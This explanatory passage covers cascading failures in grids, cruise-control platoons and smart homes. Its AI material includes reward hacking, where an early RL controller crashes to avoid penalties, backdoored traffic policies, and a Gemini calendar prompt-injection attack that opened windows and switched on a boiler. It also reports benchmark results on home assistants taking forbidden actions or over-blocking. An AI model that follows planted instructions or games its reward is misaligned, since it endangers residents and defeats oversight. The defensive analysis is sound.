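Their detailed model makes the reply persuasive, but the result is hard for others to check because the grid's identity is confidential. The protection that saved the grid in the 10% attack also cut off about 4,100 MW of customer demand. Repeated attacks might use up the automatic disconnections, but each round would also switch off some of the hijacked appliances, and Huang and colleagues left open which would run out first.

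Grid operators can also prepare. In a 2019 follow-up, Soltan and colleagues calculated how to share the load among generators so that an attack would not overload any line. On a model of New England's grid, protecting against an 8% change in demand raised operating costs by 2% to 6%, depending on the method. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely at the time but thought they could become more likely.

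*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) partly revised the conclusion of the reply, which Cardenas had co-written. Its simulations confirmed that existing protections stop most attacks spread evenly over a grid. But an attacker who knew the state of the grid and chose the time and area accordingly succeeded much more often, with fewer devices. The automatic disconnections are also spread evenly, so they do little for a shortage in one area. Spain's scheme had a related weakness in 2025, when it could not stop a cascade driven by voltage.

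Shekari and colleagues propose a different way of choosing which customers to disconnect from the grid. They demonstrated the improved attack on much smaller models than the one in the 2019 reply, including one with 39 nodes, so it is uncertain whether the attack would work on a large real grid.

A random delay inside each appliance would also weaken such an attack, unless the intruder could switch it off. Britain's rule requires the maximum delay to be remotely adjustable, so an intruder who took over that connection might be able to shorten the delay for many chargers at once.

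## Cars that follow one another, from cruise control to learned controllers

Cars in a lane act one after another, whereas thermostats and car chargers cause trouble by acting at the same moment. A small change of speed at the front can grow as it passes from car to car. This sometimes brings busy traffic to a halt with no crash, roadworks or slow lorry ahead, which engineers call a phantom traffic jam.

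Suppose a line of cars drives at a steady speed and the first car slows by 1 metre per second (m/s). The second driver reacts a moment late, after the gap has shrunk. Matching the first car's new speed would only stop the gap from shrinking. To restore it, the second car has to drive more slowly than the first for a while, so its speed dips further. The third driver then reacts to this larger dip. The disturbance can grow this way without anything disconnecting, unlike in the Spanish blackout.

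### The string-stability condition

The gain is the size of one car's change in speed divided by the size of the change in speed of the car ahead. It depends on frequency, because a car may follow slow changes smoothly and overreact to quick ones, or the reverse. A line of cars is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, written |Γ(ω)| ≤ 1 for all ω.

A gain of 1.1 at a single frequency breaks the condition. At that frequency, a 1 m/s dip in speed grows to about 2.6 m/s after 10 cars and 6.7 m/s after 20. If the gain stayed the same, the 36th car, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), would stop.

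### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car when the vehicle ahead is too close. The driver still steers. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,900 kilometres. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as a sudden five-second dip, and the test car followed with its ACC on.

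The makers' code was a black box, so the researchers fitted a fixed rule to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *η* − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

*T* is the car's target time gap, and *η* is its target gap at a standstill. *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. A fifth number is the sensor delay.

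If the delay is zero, the string-stability condition for this rule is *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2. One of the tested cars, a full-size sedan, had *k*₁ = 0.052, *k*₂ = 0.338 and *T* = 0.82 seconds at its shortest following distance, so the left side is 0.59. With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted for all seven cars at the shortest and longest following distances, the left side never exceeds 0.9. Sensor delay makes the condition stricter. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their own analysis and also found that all seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

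Based on the formula, possible remedies are a longer gap or a stronger response to the speed of the car ahead. A car that keeps a two-second gap passes if *k*₂ is at least 0.5, but the highest value among the tested cars was 0.338.

The researchers then put seven of the sedans in a line behind a lead car at 80 kilometres an hour, all set to the shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed by about 10 kilometres an hour, each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead, and the last slowed by about 40 kilometres an hour. The slowdown grew by an average of 23% per car. The last car's speed fell below the minimum for its ACC, which switched off and returned control to the driver just when the disturbance was largest.

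In a simulation of the same test, the last car slowed only to about 54 kilometres an hour, so the fitted rules probably understate the problem. In simulated lines of the other car models, one model's ACC switched off in any line longer than four cars, while another's stayed on in lines of up to 15.

These results don't show that ACC makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way, and human drivers also amplify disturbances. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, found that a string-unstable ACC can still dampen some disturbances in a line of moderate length. Both studies predate current cars, whose makers may have changed the ACC settings.

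### One controlled car on a ring

A single car can also calm the traffic around it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) had 21 or 22 cars drive around a 260-metre single-lane circular track. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every experiment, although the track had no junctions or lane changes. The researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds before changing how one car drove.

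They tried two hand-written programs and a specially trained human driver. The first program, FollowerStopper, holds a chosen speed close to the average of the traffic and slows the car, to a stop if necessary, when the car ahead gets too close. The second estimates the average speed from the car's own recent driving. With either program, the car lets a gap open when the traffic ahead speeds up and uses that gap when the traffic slows again, so the cars behind have less reason to brake.

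All three methods dissolved the waves. Fuel use fell by up to 40%, and up to 15% more cars passed a given point per hour. The human driver also succeeded, which suggests that the benefit comes from driving style and doesn't require automation.

A single controlled car has more effect on a ring than on a motorway, because a wave on a ring keeps coming back to it. On a motorway, the car can only calm the traffic behind it, and other drivers may move into the gap it leaves. Stern and colleagues also told the drivers to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves but probably made the waves stronger. A person steered the controlled car throughout, and *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) classes it as level 2, which requires constant supervision by a human driver.

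### A hundred cars near Nashville

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The organisers expected these cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic, with 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each one, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023).

Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues running a learned controller, which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. Their schedule lists more than 80 Nissans on Wednesday and Thursday and 100 on Friday. The Friday figure is probably rounded, because AutoVision News' *AI-Equipped Vehicles Could Help Smooth Traffic Congestion According to Recent Study* reports that the test also included a Toyota and a Cadillac model. On Wednesday, one car ran a hand-written controller.

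Three systems together set the speed of each Nissan:

- A program on a central server, the Speed Planner, calculated target speeds for each stretch of road. Its traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes.
- A neural network in the car, which was the learned part, read the target speed and the car's own recent motion. It then chose a speed and one of three following distances for the car's ACC.
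- The factory-fitted ACC worked the accelerator and brakes and kept the car from getting too close to the one ahead.

The cars exchanged no messages with one another. Hand-written limits kept the network's chosen speed between 32 and 117 kilometres an hour and close to each car's current speed.

### How the controller learned

The engineers trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The lead car repeated a real drive recorded on Interstate 24. One automated car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the automated car, reacting in ways that let traffic waves grow. The first versions of the controller failed.

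| Version | Scoring | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for hard acceleration or braking | Very large gaps, and crashes that avoided further penalties |
| 2 | Points for every time step, and a penalty for gaps that are too short or too long | More crashes, and higher fuel use in most cases |
| 3 | Fuel use of all 25 cars, over longer runs | No crashes and 20% better mileage, but always the longest gap allowed |
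| 4 | A further small penalty for long gaps | Reasonable gaps and 23% better mileage |
| 5, used on the road | A further penalty for departing from the target speed | Reasonable gaps and 23% better mileage |

In version 1, the car lost points for every moment of driving, so a crash that ended the run could score better than a long, careful drive. Jang and colleagues note that the best way to save fuel is to stop, unless something discourages it. Version 3 worked better because its score included the cars behind, and a car that saves its own fuel doesn't necessarily reduce the fuel used by the traffic as a whole.

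The improvement depended heavily on the traffic. In one congested scenario with 4% automated cars, the final controller improved mileage by 9.1%. In free-flowing traffic, a network trained for low speeds cut the average speed by more than a quarter, so the engineers used a separate network above 97 kilometres an hour.

### Five mornings on the road

CIRCLES had 702 applicants for the driving jobs and trained 170 of them, so that 100 could be on the road at a time. The automation controlled only speed, so a person had to steer every car. The consortium's account, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, calls the vehicles partially autonomous.

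On Monday, more than 80 Nissans drove with ordinary adaptive cruise control while five used the learned controller. In those five, the speed setting jumped to 95 kilometres an hour when the car was fully stopped, and the Speed Planner sent only default values or nothing. Rain cancelled the main run on Tuesday. On Wednesday the fleet used the learned controller, but the server was offline for about ten minutes, and in some places the software misidentified eastbound cars as westbound. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all because the computation per query had grown exponentially. The engineers then stored its results for reuse, which made queries more than 100 times faster, and their log lists no problems for Friday.

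All the cars depended on the same server, so each server failure was a common-cause failure. But the server only advised the cars on speed. Each car's ACC could still keep its distance from the car ahead, and a driver was at the wheel, so losing the server should have affected traffic smoothing more than safety. Losing the connection affects safety more directly for a robotaxi that responds by stopping in its lane.

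### What the cameras recorded

A system of 276 cameras tracked all traffic on 6.8 kilometres of the road and recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. Most paths were short, lasting 18 seconds on average, because the software often lost a vehicle and started a new path.

Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car, because they could not know how the same traffic would have flowed without those cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a direct comparison, and it had rained on the one morning without the fleet. Vehicles close behind an automated car had steadier speeds and lower estimated fuel use. In slow traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of an automated car (10.2) than between 300 and 600 metres (14.4).

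This pattern is consistent with the cars smoothing the traffic, but it has other possible explanations. The organisers assigned the cars to particular lanes, so vehicles near an automated car may have been in lanes or at times with steadier traffic anyway. The fuel estimate is also hard to interpret because it measures consumption at each moment, and vehicles close behind an automated car drove more slowly. A slower vehicle can burn less fuel per second without burning less per kilometre.

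The test shows that a controller trained in simulation can run on a large fleet in real rush-hour traffic. It is much weaker evidence for operation without drivers, because people steered and could brake at any time, the factory ACC handled the distance to the car ahead, and engineers repaired faults overnight. Evidence for driverless operation would have to include how often the drivers took over and what would have happened if they had not, and speeds and fuel estimates don't show either.

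### Policies that learn together

The engineers trained the Nashville controller with only one automated car in the simulation, so it couldn't learn to depend on how another automated car behaved. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each program adapts to the others as they learn. This can make the group very effective, but each program's policy (its learned way of choosing actions) becomes partly a response to the particular programs it trained with.

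Robots that learned to coordinate with one partner can fail with another, even if each works as trained. Suppose pairs of robots learn to pass each other in a corridor. Keeping left works as well as keeping right, so some pairs learn one and some the other. If both habits are equally common, two robots from different pairs will get in each other's way half the time. If a task depends on five independent choices of this kind, robots from different pairs will agree on all five only one time in 32. Tests of the original pairs would never reveal this problem. Aircraft collision avoidance systems prevent it by using a convention fixed in a common specification.

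Some jointly learned policies are less fragile. Jang and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of a Californian freeway in which many automated cars learned at the same time. Each could measure only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. With 10% of the traffic automated, average fuel use fell by 25%. The policy still saved fuel when the researchers changed the share of automated cars or the speed of the traffic ahead, although they had trained it with only one value of each. It relied on the car ahead, which any car can measure, and not on messages or habits particular to its training partners. However, the simulation did not include partners trained separately, so it did not test the corridor problem.

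A policy trained to brake an empty car on a dry road may brake too late when the car is loaded and the road is wet. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) therefore varies the mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip of a simulated car that has to dampen oscillations in a line of cars. The controller infers these hidden properties from experience and adapts its driving to them. A partner's policy is harder to infer, because the partner also reacts to what the car does.

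Late messages are dangerous when a policy has learned to rely on prompt ones. Suppose two cars are driving at 25 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the first sends a message as it starts to brake. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the second car covers before it reacts. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, that distance is 2.5 metres, so a policy trained with this delay can learn to keep a 10-metre gap. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it is 15 metres, and the cars collide. Engineers can vary the delay during training, but the policy will then learn to keep longer gaps, which loses some of the benefit of the messages.

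Tampering is harder to detect than delay. An attacker who can alter the training may plant a backdoor, which makes a policy behave normally until a particular trigger appears. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) examines such backdoors in learned traffic controllers. In its simulation of a ring road, the untampered controller removed the stop-and-go waves in about 50 seconds. A backdoored controller could pass the same test if its trigger, perhaps a rare combination of speeds and gaps, did not occur. The test would then give no reason to make other cars keep a longer distance from it.

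Jointly trained policies are already in use on public roads, though human drivers still control the brakes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system that sets speed limits for drivers on Interstate 24. If it sets a poor limit, drivers can still respond to the traffic they see.

### How one agent's trouble raises the risk for others

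In *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate how the risk to a group changes when one member comes close to failing. Their agents follow fixed rules and do not learn. In the main example, a team of robots has to agree on a time to meet. Each robot keeps an estimate of that time and continually moves it towards the estimates it receives from other robots. The estimates arrive late, and random noise disturbs every estimate. A robot fails if its estimate is too far from the group's average.

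The method uses the correlation between two robots' deviations from the average. Suppose robots A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 minute and a failure limit of 2 minutes, and their deviations have a correlation of 0.6.

| A's deviation | B's expected deviation | Chance that B is beyond its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 0 | 4.6% |
| 0 minutes | 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 minute | 0.6 minutes | 4.1% |
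| 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 15.9% |
| 3 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 40.1% |

B's expected deviation is 0.6 times A's. Knowing A's deviation also reduces the uncertainty about B's from 1 minute to 0.8 minutes. An operator can therefore act when A's deviation reaches 2 minutes, without waiting for B to deviate.

Liu and colleagues also calculate B's average deviation in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, which reflects how badly B might fail as well as how often. When another robot fails, they update the result with a short formula instead of repeating the whole calculation, which saves time in large groups.

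The pattern of connections determines where the risk is highest. If each robot exchanges estimates only with its neighbours in a line, a failure mostly raises the risk nearby. If all robots communicate through one central robot, that robot has the highest risk. If every robot communicates with all the others, the risk is the same for all remaining robots, wherever the failure occurred.

Adding connections can make a group less safe, because robots that react strongly to old information overcorrect. Suppose every robot receives estimates from all the others with a delay of 0.05 seconds, and each connection corrects a difference at a rate of 1 per second. The group settles only if the number of robots multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. A group of 31 meets this condition, but in a group of 32 the estimates swing further and further apart. If the robots are connected in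 a line instead, a group of any size can settle with the same delay.

Weak connections are also a problem, because noise builds up faster than the robots correct it. The best strength lies between the two extremes, and even then some deviation remains. Liu and colleagues derived a lower bound on the risk for any choice of connections, and found no violations in 10,000 random networks of 20 agents. A designer can use the bound to reject an unattainable safety target before trying out any networks.

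The calculation assumes that every message has the same delay, that the connections never change and that a failed robot's deviation is an extreme case of ordinary noise. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the simulated line of 20 agents, noise alone typically moves an agent by less than 0.02 units, while the failure limit is 4. If an agent reaches the limit, the cause is almost certainly something other than noise, such as a broken sensor or an intruder.

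Such an agent can do much more harm than the correlations imply. If one robot's estimate is stuck at the wrong time and the others keep moving towards it, they all end up at the wrong time, even though the others are following their rule correctly. The group then agrees, so a check for disagreement raises no alarm. Robots can protect themselves by ignoring the most extreme estimates they receive, but only if they receive enough estimates. In a line, each robot has at most two neighbours, and if their estimates differ, it can't tell which one is wrong.

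## Smart homes with interfering devices and AI assistants

A household device can react to heat, light, smoke or movement from any appliance nearby, whereas a car in a line reacts mainly to the car ahead. Suppose a timer switches on an electric heater at 3 pm in January so that the living room is warm when the residents come home at 6 pm. Sunlight also heats the room, and by 4 pm it is 27 degrees. The previous July, the residents had set the window to open above 26 degrees. Every device works as programmed, but the window opens and a burglar could climb into the empty house during the two hours before the residents return.

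A rule against opening windows in an empty house helps only if the system correctly detects that nobody is there. Ding, Hu and Cheng describe in *IOTSAFE* how a robot vacuum can defeat such a rule. The vacuum starts cleaning at noon, a motion sensor detects it, and an app switches the house to its "someone is home" setting. The rule then no longer keeps the window closed. Ding and colleagues present this as an attack, but a vacuum on its ordinary schedule could have the same effect. If different companies made the heater, the sensor and the window, it is also unclear who should pay for a burglary.

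### Interference through software and through the room

Owners usually connect household devices with small programs called apps, which wait for an event and then send a command. The apps in the early research followed fixed rules, and nobody approved their commands. Two apps can interfere with each other in software if they use the same device or setting. For example, one app might turn on a light after sunset, and another might unlock the door whenever that light goes on.

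Apps can also interfere with each other through physical conditions in the room, even if they share no device. A toaster that runs too long can set off a smoke alarm, light from a television can affect a light sensor, and a noisy waste disposal unit can trigger a sound sensor. These links are harder to find because they don't appear in the apps' code. They depend on where the devices are, since a heater in the bedroom barely affects a sensor in the living room. They also depend on time, because a lamp triggers a light sensor at once but a heater may need 20 minutes to trigger a temperature sensor. Two heaters together can push a room past a temperature limit that neither would reach alone.

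### The search for dangerous combinations

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) looks for interference by analysing the code of apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. It works out every combination of device states that the apps can produce and checks whether any of them breaks a safety property, such as "the alarm sounds whenever there is smoke". Ten two-state devices, such as leak sensors (wet or dry) and valves (open or closed), have 1,024 combined states, and adding a thermostat with dozens of possible temperatures multiplies that number by dozens. Soteria therefore groups together temperatures that lead to the same app behaviour.

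One demonstration combines a smoke-alarm app with a leak-detector app. During a fire, the first app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers. The leak detector then senses water and closes the main valve, which stops the sprinklers. In another demonstration, smoke causes one app to turn on a light, the light causes a second app to set the house to "home", and that causes a third app to lock the front door during a fire.

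Celik and colleagues then tested 65 real apps against 35 properties. Nine apps, all from the user community, broke at least one property on their own. None of the 35 official apps did, probably because SmartThings reviewed those by hand. The researchers also examined 28 groups of apps that a household might install together. Three groups broke 11 properties, and all three included official apps. Reviewing apps one at a time cannot catch such combinations. In one of the three groups, changing the home's setting could switch off the security system, the smoke detector and the heater.

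Some violations were deliberate. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, and an owner said he used it as a reminder to water his Christmas tree. Another app switched lights on and off in an empty house, which can make burglars think someone is home. When a program finds that an app breaks a property, only the owner can say whether that is a fault.

Soteria did not model heat, smoke or light passing between devices. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018) addressed this by looking for apps that change a physical quantity that other apps respond to. It found 162 possible interaction chains among 185 official apps and rated 37 of them highly risky. The analysis did not consider where the devices were, so some of these chains might not occur in a real home.

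In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested such predictions in real rooms by switching devices on and watching the sensors. In a three-room apartment with 33 devices, the older method predicted 130 interactions. The tests found 39, including 17 that the method had missed, so only 22 of its predictions were correct. One of the missed interactions was a coffee machine affecting a humidity sensor. The tests took two hours, mostly because the temperature sensors reported only every 8 or 15 minutes. If the owner later adds or moves a device, the system learns that device's effects from ordinary use, without repeating the full test.

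Slow sensors also delay safety rules. In one test, a rule meant to switch off all heating when the room passed 26.7 degrees acted 11 minutes late, at 28 degrees. The room warmed to almost 29 degrees with the heating off and stayed hot for up to 75 minutes. IoTSafe therefore fits a simple model to the room's temperature readings and applies the hand-written rule to the predicted temperature. In the same test, it switched off the heater 18 minutes ahead, and the room did not overheat. IoTSafe predicted 53 of 55 risky readings, counting warnings that came up to three minutes late.

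Ozmen (2023) later reported 16 distinct violations in a real home with 39 apps and 14 controllable devices. These studies mostly leave out the residents, who open windows and override thermostats for reasons the apps don't record.

In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used language models to play the residents of a simulated room with seven devices. Every 30 minutes, a model received the time, temperature, humidity and device states and chose new settings. A program checked ten safety rules every minute, using outdoor weather records from 2018 to 2023. The home broke only four of the rules without a simulated resident, but adding one made violations of all ten more likely. The rule "the window is closed when nobody is home" was then among those broken most often.

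These results probably do not show how people behave. Li and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of real residents, and they used Vicuna and Llama 2, which are old and weak models. Their instructions to the models used 1 to mean "on" for most devices, but 0 to mean "open" for the window. A model that wrote 0 to leave the window alone would have opened it, so some of the violations may be mistakes in following the format. The method is still useful for finding situations that the rules don't cover, which engineers can then check by hand.

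### Assistants that choose the action

In newer systems, a language model receives a request or an alert, selects which sensors to read and chooses the commands. Residents no longer have to write a rule for every situation.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that each controlled a wheeled robot and the networked devices in a simulated house. Several of the benchmark's 20 tasks begin with the same alert, but its cause differs. A smoke alarm can mean that a pan is about to catch fire, that it is already burning, that a resident is frying food or that the sensor is faulty. The model has to switch off the stove in the first two cases and call the emergency services only if there is a fire. If someone is cooking, it must leave the stove on.

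| Model | Overall score | Tasks passed in each of two runs | Failed runs with a forbidden action | Failed runs with a missed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12 and 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 11 and 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 10 and 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 11 and 10 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.0% | 8 and 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 5 and 6 | 12 | 2 |

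The overall score gives equal weight to five groups of tasks, such as hazards and household chores. Across all models, 42 failed runs included a forbidden action and 16 lacked a required one. Astra, Gemini and Luna usually cut off the stove or the water within a second of a hazard alarm. They sent 39 of their 40 shutoff commands before looking at any camera image. When a resident was cooking, Astra switched off the stove after about half a second and identified the cook about 15 seconds later.

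The models had time to take a picture before acting. The pan caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm, and the three models that took a picture first typically needed 17 to 25 seconds. That excludes computing time, because the simulation paused while a model computed its answer, but even Qwen, the slowest, typically needed only about 89 seconds more. A burst hose leaves less time because, at 40 litres a minute, it reaches the benchmark's 60-litre limit in 90 seconds. One of Qwen's runs would have exceeded that limit if its computing time had counted.

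An assistant also has to use the evidence it gathers. In one task, Astra photographed a tipped watering can but still shut off the water main. When the researchers removed its access to the networked devices, it passed the task because it could no longer close the valve.

The benchmark counts an interrupted meal and a missed emergency call as equal failures, though the consequences differ greatly. A household might reasonably prefer an assistant that cuts off the stove too often to one that misses emergency calls. The ratio of 42 to 16 therefore shows how the models tend to fail but doesn't measure the harm. Gemma took no forbidden action in the main test, but it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the water for a real leak.

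Gemma was worse at avoiding forbidden actions in other houses. ElMallah and colleagues tested it in ten more simulated homes, where it passed 42% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It took forbidden actions in 15 runs, and in seven of eight homes it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. A scripted program had completed all of these tasks, so they were possible in the new layouts.

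### Automation rules and recovery from faults

Household assistants do better with clear instructions. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of the tasks when it could query the home step by step. It completed 94% of simple control tasks but only 64% of tasks that required an automation rule, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects motion. When it received a summary of the whole home at the start, it got 70.7% of the rules right.

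An error in a rule can do more harm than one in a single command, because the rule keeps running when nobody is watching. If a model gets each rule right 70.7% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting ten rules all right is about 3% (0.707¹⁰). The benchmark checks each rule's trigger and action, so it does not test for combinations like the heater and the window. An assistant that writes new rules every week could add such combinations faster than a household could notice them.

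Larger homes were also harder. When given a summary of the home, Gemini succeeded 95.3% of the time in the simplest homes and 83.8% in the most complex. The models in this benchmark are a generation older than the best ones in HomeLoop, so newer models may do better.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tests how well models respond after something in the home has failed. The cases include power failures, cloud outages, contradictory sensors and faulty updates. Answers are scored with F1, which falls when a model leaves out a necessary command or adds a wrong one. For example, if a repair needs four commands and the model sends two correct ones and two wrong ones, it scores 50%.

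The best result on 25 test cases was 48.6%, compared with 89.9% on ordinary commands for several devices. The gap is large enough to be convincing despite a ten-point margin of error on the lower figure. The study also found that models recover better when they work in repeated steps, but the evidence for this is much weaker because the differences are smaller than the margins of error. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose inexpensive models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest ones would perform.

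### Why a system that never acts scores 82%

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can distinguish a resident's command from a voice on television, text on a screen or a conversation between people. They acted out and filmed 17 scenes. In 14 of them the right decision was not to act, so a useless system that never acts would score 82.4%. It would score 99% if only one situation in a hundred required action.

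Zhang and colleagues therefore report two rates. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of the 14 no-action scenes in which the system acts. The safe-completion rate is the share of the other three scenes in which it does what it should.

| System | Accuracy | Acted when it should not | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 82.4% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Simple detectors for wake words, body poses and on-screen text | 17.6% | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
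| Model that sees video | 76.5% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| The same model with a speech transcript | 58.8% | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Three models with different roles | 82.4% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| One model that judges two others' decisions | 64.7% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 |

The three models with different roles blocked the action in every scene, so their score matches that of a system that never acts. In one of the three scenes that required action, a person had really fallen, and every arrangement with a language model failed to raise the alarm. The scenes are too few for precise rates, since one scene changes the last column by 33 percentage points. The results for the simple detectors also describe only what such detectors would do, because they were not run.

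Zhang and colleagues propose combining a motion or radar sensor, which detects possible falls, with a language model that filters out false alarms. With the models they tested, this would not have helped the person who fell, because a model that fails to recognise a fall would discard the sensor's correct alarm or, at best, ask the person to confirm it.

### An invitation that operated windows and a boiler

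An attacker can deliberately plant the kind of command that a television might produce by accident. In prompt injection, an AI assistant follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this in 2025 with assistants based on Google's Gemini, which could read a user's calendar and control devices in the home.

The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user asked the assistant about upcoming events, the model processed the title along with the request and treated the hidden instructions as if the user had given them. In the demonstrations, it opened windows, switched on a boiler and controlled the lights. The attacker needed only the user's email address and never broke into the house's network or any device.

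The attack worked because one assistant had access to both the calendar, where anyone can send an invitation, and the home, where only the residents should be able to open a window. The assistant connected the two much as the warm room connected the heater to the window, but through a learned model instead of a fixed rule.

The researchers rated each threat by how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do, and they rated 73% of the threats high to critical. They then re-estimated the risks assuming several defences were in place, such as keeping calendar data away from the part of the system that controls the home.

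| Effect in the home | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on a boiler | High | Low |
| Switching lights on or off | High | Low |

The window received the highest rating because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the residents. Experts based these ratings on judgement, not measured frequencies, and assumed that an attacker wants to target a particular home.

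Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and gave it the 90 days it requested to prepare defences. Google then extended user confirmations to sensitive actions, including device control, and added filters for suspicious links and hidden instructions. It called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had demonstrated them on Google's working products. Google reported that the defences held when it reran the original attacks and many variations.

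The weakness remains because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's text in the same form. A filter can recognise known kinds of hidden instructions, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Even with the defences they assumed, the researchers rated the window a medium risk. Their study covered only Gemini, so it does not show how well other companies' assistants resist such attacks.

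### Dependence on remote servers

On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to other companies, disrupted household devices far from the affected data centres in northern Virginia. Two automatic programs that maintained internet addresses interfered with each other and emptied the address record of an important database. Services that relied on the database then failed, and full recovery took most of the day.

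Many owners of Ring doorbells and cameras lost access to them, and Alexa speakers stopped responding. Some Eight Sleep mattresses, which heat, cool and tilt, stayed too warm or got stuck in a raised position because their app could not reach the company's servers. Eight Sleep later added a mode that lets a phone control the mattress directly over Bluetooth.

This was a common-cause failure like the suspected loss of the cloud connection in Wuhan, but it affected products from unrelated makers. A household that buys its doorbell, speaker and bed from three companies is no better protected from such an outage if all three rent servers from the same provider. The danger depends on what a device does without a connection. A doorbell that stops sending pictures is a nuisance, while a heater that keeps following its last command could overheat a room. If heaters in many homes turn back on at the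 same time when the servers recover, they can overload the local grid.

### What the remedies cost

Limited permissions restrict what an assistant can do, whatever text it reads. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their assistant a temporary access key that the owner could cancel at any time, and they left out the functions that control the operating system and the network. When they asked the assistant to use those functions, it tried other tools but failed. These limits also prevent the assistant from repairing a fault in the operating system or the network. In HomeLoop, an assistant without access to the water valve could not overreact to a spill, but it also could not have stopped the water from a burst hose.

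Safety rules enforced outside the assistant can block individual commands. Celik, Tan and McDaniel built IoTGuard, which monitors apps as they run and blocks any command that would lead to an unsafe state. Because the rules are separate from the apps, a badly written or malicious app cannot ignore them. But a rule can still choose the wrong action if it lacks information about the situation. Closing the water valve whenever the leak sensor is wet makes sense for a burst pipe, but it is the wrong response to a spilled watering can and dangerous if the water is coming from fire sprinklers.

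Asking the resident to confirm hazardous actions would stop the invitation attack if the resident reads the question. Suppose an assistant carries out 40 commands a day, two of which involve a window, lock, stove or heater. Asking about every command would mean 14,600 questions a year, and the resident would probably start approving them without reading, as the overloaded reviewers of other AI systems did. Asking only about the hazardous ones would mean 730. A model that hears and sees the room might still ask too often. One such model in PromptShield Home asked the user in 82% to 100% of the scenes, depending on what information it received. Its decisions also changed between repeated runs in 16 of 17 scenes, so its questions were not a sign of careful judgement.

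Confirmation also takes time. If a resident needs three minutes to answer a message about a pan that ignites after 170 seconds, the answer comes too late. One solution is to ask before switching a stove on, but not before switching it off. This doesn't work for every device, because closing a water valve can stop a flood but can also cut off the water to a sprinkler.

A list of hazardous devices can miss indirect effects. If opening a window requires confirmation but switching on a heater doesn't, an attacker can use the heater to trigger a rule that opens the window when the room gets hot. Every command to open the window should therefore require confirmation, including those from fixed rules. On hot afternoons, the window would then stay shut until the resident confirmed.

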